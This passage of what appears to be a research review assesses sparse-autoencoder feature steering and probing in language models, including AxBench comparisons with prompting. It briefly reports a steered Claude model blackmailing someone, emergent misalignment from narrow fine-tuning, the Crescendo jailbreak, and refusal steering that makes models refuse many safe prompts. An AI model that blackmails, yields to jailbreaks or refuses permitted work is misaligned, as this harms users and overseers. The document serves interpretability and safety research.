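Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides separately in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They began by multiplying each feature's decoder direction by the weights that turn the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if no later layer changed its contribution. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activations that fall on those same tokens. To get its output score, the researchers strengthen the feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and compute

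(1 − r/V) p

before and after, where r is the rank of the highest-placed token on the list, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the opposite. One early feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat the word "school". A later feature, for hair, has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

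A developer who picks features by the texts that activate them will therefore often pick detectors, which may be poor controls. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, a 2026 paper, also reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it, across several steering methods and tasks. Results on steering benchmarks improve when developers choose features by output score instead.

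Features in the middle layers scored low on both of Arad's measures, but they may still have an effect. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature can change which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, or how much attention a token receives. The refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked this way. A list of the words that a feature promotes would not show this effect.

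### Labels based on output

If a label misses what a feature does, researchers can write the label from the feature's effect on the model's output instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One gives the labelling model the tokens the feature's direction promotes, as in Arad's method. The other clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

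The researchers tested whether each label described what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and, separately, with each of two random features. A judge picked which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

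Labels written from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels written from outputs did better on the output test. On the output test, for features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right texts 49% of the time with input-based labels and 55–57% with output-based ones. Combining both sources gave the best results on both tests. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest that the feature concerns trade wars and bidding wars, which neither label would convey alone.

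The gain is useful but small. An output-based label still often fails to identify the feature's effect, even when the alternatives are random features rather than similar ones.

Sometimes a label also misdescribes the inputs that activate a feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to test Anthropic's claims about steering, and reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

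Another feature, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". Turning it down in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards also fired on exposure in photography, and suppressing it affected both meanings. In these cases, each feature's effect matched the texts that activated it, and only the automatic label was wrong.

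Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often did little. They used strengths ranging from 2 for the first coffee feature to 15 or more for others. They chose individual examples and did not measure how common such failures are. Still, the examples show that a developer cannot rely on a label and a standard strength from a published dictionary to make an intervention work.

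### The shape of a feature's effects

Even when a feature has a real effect, that effect may differ in every context. Ablating feature i always changes the activation along the same direction, d_i, but later layers process that change together with information from the rest of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure how much the effect varies.

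They take a context c in which the feature is active and run the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's reconstruction h' and once from the same reconstruction without the feature. If s_c(h) is the list of scores that the model gives to all possible next tokens, the effect of removing the feature is

Δ_c = s_c(h' − z_i d_i) − s_c(h')

Both runs start from the reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't be mistaken for the feature's effect. The researchers repeat this for up to 64 contexts and scale each Δ_c to length 1, which leaves only its direction. They then average the dot products of all pairs of directions. If the feature always changes the scores in the same direction, the average is 1. If it lowers only the score of "apple" in one context and only the score of "car" in another, the dot product of those two effects is 0.

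A low average can have several causes, so the method then tests for other patterns. The effects might point in opposite directions along one line, form a few clusters, or lie in a space of only a few dimensions. If they spread over many dimensions, the method classes them as diffuse.

Hoang and colleagues applied this to one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. One group of features helps the model recall which country a city is in. The other group is active when the model has to use information from the prompt, for example by copying a word that followed an earlier pattern, applying a made-up rule or translating a word. The table combines the three SAEs and leaves out features with too few measurable effects.

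| Pattern of effects | Factual features | Context-dependent features |
|---|---|---|
| One stable direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Another simple pattern | 2,058 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No pattern the tests could identify | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |

Hardly any feature in either group had one stable effect. The factual features more often had effects confined to a few dimensions. Among features with an identifiable pattern, 55% of the factual ones had diffuse effects, compared with 93% of the context-dependent ones. Diffuse effects make sense for an operation such as copying, because the feature has to help produce a different word each time.

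When the researchers removed nine of the context-dependent features together during a task that links words to labels, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A set of features can therefore be necessary for a task even if none of them provides a fixed direction for steering the model's behaviour.

The result is less damaging to steering than the table may suggest. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, so a feature could lower the score of "France" every time and still count as diffuse if its effects on other words varied enough. Such a feature would be adequate for suppressing one word, but it would be a problem for a developer who needs to know the side effects in advance. The study also ablated features rather than clamping them to high values, and it covered one layer of one small model.

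### Changing the strength and combining features

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that one feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength, steered with several features at once, and compared the results with those of steering in random directions. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

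One feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature up made disclaimers less common, though it should have kept them common if the label described the feature's effect. At a strength of 500, about a third of the typical length of an activation, the rate fell to 34.4% and the model began writing in a contemplative, philosophical style. At 1,000, disclaimers disappeared. Turning the feature down by 1,000 almost eliminated them too.

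Part of this change was damage to the text. At a strength of 500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic check, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of these outputs. Other steering studies that rely on such checks may therefore have overestimated how coherent their outputs were.

A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner example. Turning it down by a moderate amount reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied as usual. The researchers then screened 50 features in Qwen for similar switches and found no further convincing case. However, Qwen's text became repetitive at the strengths where its style changed, so the study doesn't show how common such switches are.

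The second experiment combined the disclaimer feature with two others, for philosophy of mind and for wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing just one of them at a strength of 500 did not disrupt unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Suppressing all three produced text laid out like a recipe, but with meaningless codes in place of some of the content. A strict test for such codes flagged 7 of 72 outputs. It flagged 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by about the same amount.

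The random directions show that the size of the push alone can't explain this failure. The choice of features also mattered. When the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features, none of the 360 outputs contained the codes, though many were damaged in other ways.

It is less clear that combining features causes the damage. The three directions are nearly at right angles, so suppressing all of them at 500 is about as large a push as suppressing one at 955. When the researchers suppressed the philosophy feature alone at 1,000, 1 of 90 outputs contained the codes. With so few outputs, that is too close to 7 of 72 to settle the matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features badly damaged 5 of 24 outputs on unrelated tasks, an equally large push on one feature damaged 3 of 24, and random directions damaged none of 120. There is better evidence, across the three models, that pushes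 along feature directions do more harm than random pushes of the same size. A developer who suppresses several risky features at once can't assume that the combination is safe just because each edit was safe separately.

### Side effects on other concepts

An intervention can also change the meaning of text that stays fluent, which is harder to notice than a broken recipe. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this with sentences generated from a set of grammar rules. Each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and the researchers could control how often particular values of these properties occurred together.

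By the usual measures, the SAEs separated these concepts well. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over ten or more features. The researchers then clamped the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept to five times its maximum. Using probes on the last layer of the model, they compared the intended change with the changes in the other concepts:

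selectivity = size of the intended change / total size of the unintended changes

In Gemma 2 2B, the average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.32, depending on the SAE and its training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over about eight other values, such as past tense or positive sentiment, so each is about half as large as the intended change. A few features had a selectivity above 1.

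Selectivity was low even when the concepts occurred almost independently in the text used to train the SAE, so correlated training data was not the main cause. A feature that responds to a single concept can still affect several others.

The side effects were at least predictable. When the researchers steered two features together, the changes were almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone. A developer who has measured each feature's side effects might therefore be able to estimate those of a combination. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the broken recipes in Qwen. Probe readings can add up smoothly while the text remains fluent, but the text may still break down once the combined steering is strong enough. Mueller's team also used only four concepts and simple artificial sentences, so the exact scores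 may not carry over to ordinary text.

### What one successful edit proves

Making a behaviour appear by turning a feature up shows that a push in that direction can cause the behaviour, without showing that the model normally produces it that way. For example, turning up the desperation feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone, but the feature may play no part when another model does so without steering. Turning a feature down gives better evidence that the model uses it, but a large negative push does more than remove the feature and can activate something else.

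The toxic persona feature passed both tests in models fine-tuned on several subjects, which makes it the best-supported case here. But Wang and colleagues describe their task as relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could detect it automatically. They also compared models before and after short, narrow fine-tuning, so the cause was likely to stand out. Researchers looking for an unknown fault from months of varied training would have none of these advantages.

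The limit of 10% incoherent answers was reasonable for finding causes, but it would be far too loose for a product. It also wouldn't catch a fluent answer whose tone or subject had shifted, as in Mueller's experiments. The model could also be repaired without steering. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and nobody had to find a feature first.

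## Comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler vectors

Developers can already change a model's behaviour by rewriting its prompt, by fine-tuning it, or by steering with a vector computed from a few labelled examples. An SAE takes far more work to set up, so its features need to do something these methods can't, or do the same things better. Since early 2025, several groups have compared SAEs directly with these methods. SAEs usually did worse when people could name the concept in advance.

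### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and eight kinds of steering on the same concepts. The study used two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The methods that needed training data used these 144 examples, which cost less than a cent per concept.

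In the detection test, each method had to distinguish new passages containing the concept from passages without it. Some of the passages without the concept were deliberately hard, because they used a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the answer. For prompting, another language model wrote a suitable prompt. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best one for each concept, and scored it on five more. A judge model gave every answer a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

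score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a single mark of 0 makes the whole score 0. A garbled answer that mentions the concept in every line therefore scores 0, the same as a fluent answer that never mentions it.

The table gives averages over the layers. The last column is the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE feature, counting a tie as half a win.

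| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 | n/a |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
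| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

ReFT-r1, Wu and Arora's own method, learns one direction per concept, trained jointly to detect the concept and to make the example responses more likely.

An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about 17% of SAE-steered answers avoided a zero, compared with at least 45% of prompted answers. Difference-in-means vectors, the simplest kind, had a much smaller advantage over SAE features than prompting did. They averaged 0.239 against 0.165 overall, and only 0.158 against 0.140 at the later layer of Gemma 2 9B. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features.

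When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

The test puts SAEs at a disadvantage because the other methods learn a concept from its description, while an SAE feature is judged against a label that another model wrote for it. Some of those labels are wrong or too shallow, and Wu and colleagues accept that this explains part of the result. The test also favours prompting, because chat models are trained to write about a topic on request. It doesn't measure how well prompting works when users try to make the model ignore its prompt, and that possibility is one reason developers want other kinds of control.

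### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high output score, their measure of how much a feature promotes the words associated with it. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They compared these results with the published AxBench scores for ReFT-r1, 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31, and concluded that well-chosen SAE features can compete with methods that need labelled examples.

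However, the two sets of scores are not comparable. Before any filtering, Arad's SAE features already scored 0.293 and 0.387, against 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Arad's team used its own sample of instructions and its own judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also averaged the marks for concept, relevance and fluency over the five answers before taking their harmonic mean. Compared with scoring each answer separately, this can raise the score but never lower it, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. Suppose one answer gets 2, 2 and 0 for the three marks, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each answer scores 0 on its own, but their average marks of 1, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.2.

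The fair comparison is with the same team's unfiltered features, which filtering improves on by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. Part of this gain comes from leaving concepts out, because the filtered average covers only concepts whose features passed, while the other methods' averages cover every concept. In a random sample from all layers of the two Gemma models, a threshold of just 0.01 excluded about 60% of features. The excluded features may include the one for a concept that a developer needs to control.

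Combining features may help when an SAE has split a concept across several of them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, and suggests adding these neighbours to the selected set. But training the probe takes labelled examples, so this approach loses one of the main advantages of SAEs, which is that they can be trained without labels.

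### Readability and steering across 90 dictionaries

If readable features were good controls, SAEs with better labels should also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability with SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests covering label quality (through a form of detection scoring), feature absorption, reconstruction, probing with a few features and targeted edits. They measured steering with AxBench's procedure on 100 features per SAE.

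Kendall's tau between the rankings of SAEs by readability and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the share of SAE pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. If ties are rare, this result means that the more readable of two SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and slightly negative among those with 520 or more, although the negative values could easily be due to chance.

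This correlation between averages for whole dictionaries shows that a developer shouldn't choose a dictionary by its label scores alone. It leaves open whether the readable features within one dictionary steer better than the obscure ones.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then proposed a different way to choose features. They give the model a neutral opening, "From my experience,", and record the probability p of its most likely next token. They amplify one feature, record p again, and compute the change in

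C = −log p

For example, if the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. Features with larger changes in either direction rank higher. Unlike the output score, this ranking ignores which words a feature promotes, so it finds features with a strong effect of any kind.

| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
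| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score. The gains calculated from the averages in the table are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13%. All these figures may be too high, because the researchers tried subsets of different sizes, some with only a handful of features, and kept whichever steered best for each SAE. Choosing a subset by its test score makes the method look better than it would on new concepts.

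Even taken at face value, the improvement leaves most of the gap with prompting. The selected features scored 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. At the same layer of the chat version of that model, AxBench reported 0.322 for difference-in-means vectors and 1.075 for prompting, without leaving out any concepts. The comparison is rough because the concepts differ, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap with prompting.

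Wang and Hu's team also found almost no correlation between an SAE's readability and how much selecting features improved its steering (tau −0.07). They took this as a sign that readability and usefulness diverge further among the best steering features. That doesn't follow, because they correlated readability with the percentage improvement, not the final score. An SAE that steers well before selection has less room to improve, so readability could be uncorrelated with the gain even if readable SAEs still steered better after selection.

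### Matching strength and using gradients

A comparison between two interventions also depends on what researchers hold equal. A larger change to a model's activations usually has a larger effect, so researchers often scale the changes to the same length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that this scaling can change the conclusion. They took pairs of sentences that need different verbs, "is" or "are", and transferred a fixed group of SAE features from one sentence to the other. They then repeated the transfer with the same features but computed the activation strengths by a different method, and measured how closely the new effect matched the original.

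On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, scaling the two pushes to equal length left an average difference of 0.181 in the relative scores of the two verbs. Scaling them to cause an equal overall change in the model's next-token probabilities left a difference of 0.021. The original transfer made the model prefer the other verb in 175 cases. That switch was lost in 11 of them with equal length and in none with equal output change. No rule was best on every test, and on a small set of sentences about gender, matching the length separately at each token came closest.

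These results affect how researchers should compare interventions, but they don't narrow the gap with prompting, because Zhang and colleagues compared SAE interventions only with one another. AxBench largely avoids the problem by tuning steering strength separately for each method and concept.

Gradients can improve the simple methods that SAEs are compared against. A difference-in-means vector for gender, for example, is the difference between the model's average activations after reading "he" and after reading "she". A gradient is computed before either word appears. It measures how much a small increase in each number in the activation would change the model's error in predicting a chosen next word. It therefore shows which changes to the activation would make the model more likely to produce the word, whereas the difference-in-means vector reflects how reading the word affects the activation.

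Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared gradients with activations on ten models and 15 tasks. They limited the strength of every intervention so that a measure of general text prediction stayed within 1% of normal. Directions from average gradients changed the target word's probability about twice as much as directions from average activations, as long as the researchers chose a good layer for each concept. Averaging the gradients of the model's weights, and editing the weights instead of the activations, worked better still, but ordinary activations remained best for detection.

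SAE features had the smallest effects of any method, shifting the target probability by 0.05 on average. This may be partly because the researchers chose those features by their activations on the target word, whereas an intervention has to act before it. Choosing them by their activations before that word raised the average shift only to 0.075. The tests measured a single next word, so they don't show that gradient directions would work better in longer answers. But on this evidence SAE features have fallen further behind simple vectors, since a developer who can label examples now has a better one to use.

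### Detecting a concept from a few features

Readable features might have an advantage in monitoring, which requires detection but not steering. A linear probe can use thousands of numbers to fit an accidental pattern in a small training set. A probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer ways to fit such patterns, so it should work better with scarce or messy data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. It used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B, including deciding whether a headline had run on the front page and whether one statement follows from another. For each task, the SAE classifier was trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

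One study tested whether practitioners would benefit from having SAE probes available alongside standard methods. For each task, the researchers used validation data held back from training to choose the best standard method, then measured its performance on new test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. Choosing on validation data avoided favouring whichever side got lucky on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples or with very uneven classes. In direct comparisons, they did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when some training labels were wrong and when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

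A label that seems to fit a feature well can still be misleading. The best feature for recognising sentences containing "living room" was labelled "mentions of living rooms" and had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature never fired on the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat standard probes on 8.7% of tasks when both could combine information across tokens. The share was 2.2% when both used only the last token, and 19.6% when only the SAE probes could draw on all the tokens, by taking each feature's highest value. Newer SAE designs did not do significantly better than older ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels add that newer designs reconstruct activations better but don't consistently improve on most of SAEBench's practical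 tests.

A reader of that post objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse in such a comparison. The researchers used the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent every concept as a direction there. Some tasks may also need a combination of many basic features, which a probe limited to a few can't use. Those who replied agreed that letting each method use its own layer would be fairer, but doubted that it would make a big difference. The objection weakens the result as evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts. It matters less to a developer choosing a detector, since the standard probe works better whatever the reason.

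### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a task that matters directly for safety: detecting whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the work in March 2025, and it contributed to the company's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the test. The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

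Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar new prompts, but it was clearly worse than the linear probes under the new conditions, where the researchers had expected it to do better. They suspected that SAEs trained on general text lacked features for chat. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

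Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that such tests measure whether a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few concepts, not how good the SAE is. Using few concepts might not help even if the SAE had found every concept perfectly. But Smith and colleagues at DeepMind also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of features. This probe, too, did significantly worse than one trained on the original activation when the conditions changed. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information that makes a detector robust, and choosing better features can't recover it.

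Another commenter suggested that the SAE may have found the model's own concept of harm, which differs a little from the one in people's labels. The commenter proposed using SAE features to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people classified the prompt. Failure on that test would be stronger evidence against SAEs. It would not change the choice of monitor for harmful prompts, since a developer wants to catch what people consider harmful.

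### Removing a cue without labels for it

In both of these tests, labelled examples isolate the concept. SHIFT, a method from a 2024 study of SAE circuits that Marks co-wrote, is meant for cases where they don't. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier may learn to detect gender, because doing so gives the right answers on this data. A linear probe for gender trained on the same data wouldn't help, because it couldn't tell gender from profession either. SHIFT uses a person's judgement in place of the missing examples. The person reads the labels of the features that the classifier relies on, decides which ones concern gender, and ablates them.

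SHIFT reduced the gender bias, and for a while this was one of the best examples of SAEs doing something that simpler methods couldn't. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, without an SAE. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. He maintains that the argument for SHIFT still holds, because almost no other method can remove a known cue without data that isolates it.

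He gives an example closer to AI safety. A model might tell people what it believes is correct or what they believe is correct. Examples that separate the two are hard to collect when the people writing them don't know the right answer. The simple alternative to SHIFT wouldn't apply either, because there is no list of words to delete. But SHIFT hasn't been tested on this kind of case. A person would need to distinguish two very similar features by their labels, which is the task labels are weakest at. A commenter also doubted that developers would often face this situation, since they could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

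### Finding concepts nobody named

Many researchers now defend SAEs as a way to discover concepts rather than to act on known ones. Comparisons that start from a named concept can't test whether SAEs are useful for discovery.

The probing studies contain some evidence for this view. Kantamneni's team found a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences, and its output conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A panel of three language models judged about a quarter of the dataset's labels to be wrong. On those mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the regression had learned from the wrong labels. In another dataset, a feature for full stops showed that AI-written text was more likely than human-written text to end in one. At DeepMind, SAE features exposed formatting differences between the harmful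 and harmless prompts, which the researchers removed before the main test. Removing them may have helped the linear probes, which could no longer learn to rely on formatting.

Standard probes can find many of the same faults. Kantamneni's team checked sentences that logistic regression marked as ungrammatical but the grammar dataset labelled as correct, and most of them were ungrammatical. For the other dataset, the team ran the logistic regression probe over general text and found that it activated most on punctuation, which pointed to the full stops. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels still say that the work was considerably easier with SAEs, because searchable catalogues of labelled features already exist. They also expect a probe to miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third most important in a dataset, because it mixes all its cues into one direction.

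Discovery does not need the complete and exact dictionary that many people once hoped for. One participant in the discussion with Marks compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups that can suggest ideas without being the true categories. The same person was unsure whether SAEs suggest better ideas than methods that use only a model's outputs and need no expensive training. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's value to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

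Even if SAEs turn out to be good at discovering concepts, that won't help them catch up with other methods of controlling behaviour. Once a developer has found an unexpected concept with an SAE, they can name it and collect examples of it. They can then use prompting, fine-tuning or a difference-in-means vector instead of the SAE feature.

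## Trials on refusal, bias, dangerous knowledge and errors

AxBench tested whether steering could make a model write about a chosen topic. Developers have more serious uses in mind, such as making models refuse harmful requests, treat people fairly, withhold dangerous knowledge and avoid damaging mistakes. Researchers have tried using SAE features for all four, and most of these trials also measured some of the side effects.

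### Refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. To find a refusal feature, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features fired while it refused. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates from this set to a value of 12 on 250 test prompts and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

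The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model to consider safety before answering. Wild Guard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them disguised. Crescendo is an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns.

| | No change | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
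| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering with the feature made the model refuse more often but no better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. Without steering, the refusal rate was 52 percentage points higher on unsafe prompts than on safe ones. The difference was 50 points with the feature at 10 and 28 points with it at 12. The system prompt kept the difference at 51 points and barely reduced performance on knowledge or mathematics. But on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words (for example, "How can I kill a Python process?"), the model refused 55% of the safe prompts with the system prompt, compared with 36% with the feature at 10.

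O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the knowledge and mathematics tests, so unnecessary refusals don't explain its lower scores. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the model picked option C far too often. Turning up a feature for Western philosophy could damage the scores even more, and led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from strong steering in general, not from a conflict between safety and ability. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a refusal feature also lowered its mathematics score, from 79% to 61%, while raising refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80%.

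Newer models and SAEs have not removed the trade-off. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that would make two Qwen3 models refuse any request, harmful or not. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen feature raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 95%, but also of safe ones from 3% to 52%. A random feature reduced refusals of the unsafe prompts to 2%, so the effect depended on which feature was used. The researchers counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the model then complied.

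*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that stronger steering increases refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, in Gemma and Llama models. Different types of refusal had different directions in activation space, but these directions seemed to share many SAE features, and steering along them produced much the same trade-off. A more precise refusal feature may therefore not help much unless a separate mechanism controls when it is applied.

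Models also refuse when they don't know an answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied these refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, which usually begins them with "As of my knowledge cutoff". One SAE feature promotes the word "As". Kazei added that feature's direction once, just before the first word of the answer, on 30 questions the model had got wrong. When the added direction was strong enough, a typical refusal opening became the most likely next word on all 30, up from none.

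Only about a third of the full answers were refusals. In the rest, the model wrote the opening and then answered anyway. Forcing it to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals about as often. The feature therefore controlled how an answer began but not whether the model went on to refuse. Another feature, associated with apologies, was active on 97% of the model's refusals, but steering along its direction never made an answer begin with an apology.

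### Social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. For every feature, the model's general knowledge held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. Within it, the researchers measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a question-answering test, and examined the model's choices on questions about abortion and immigration.

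Several features had the expected effect. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10%, so a developer who used it to make the model more careful about gender would have had the opposite effect. It also increased measured age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age.

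Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives gave the best result. At a strength of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. Scores tended to fall across all nine categories, so the improvement is unlikely to be a chance result in one category. The estimates are noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. In a small preliminary comparison, prompting's intended and unintended effects were about as large as steering's.

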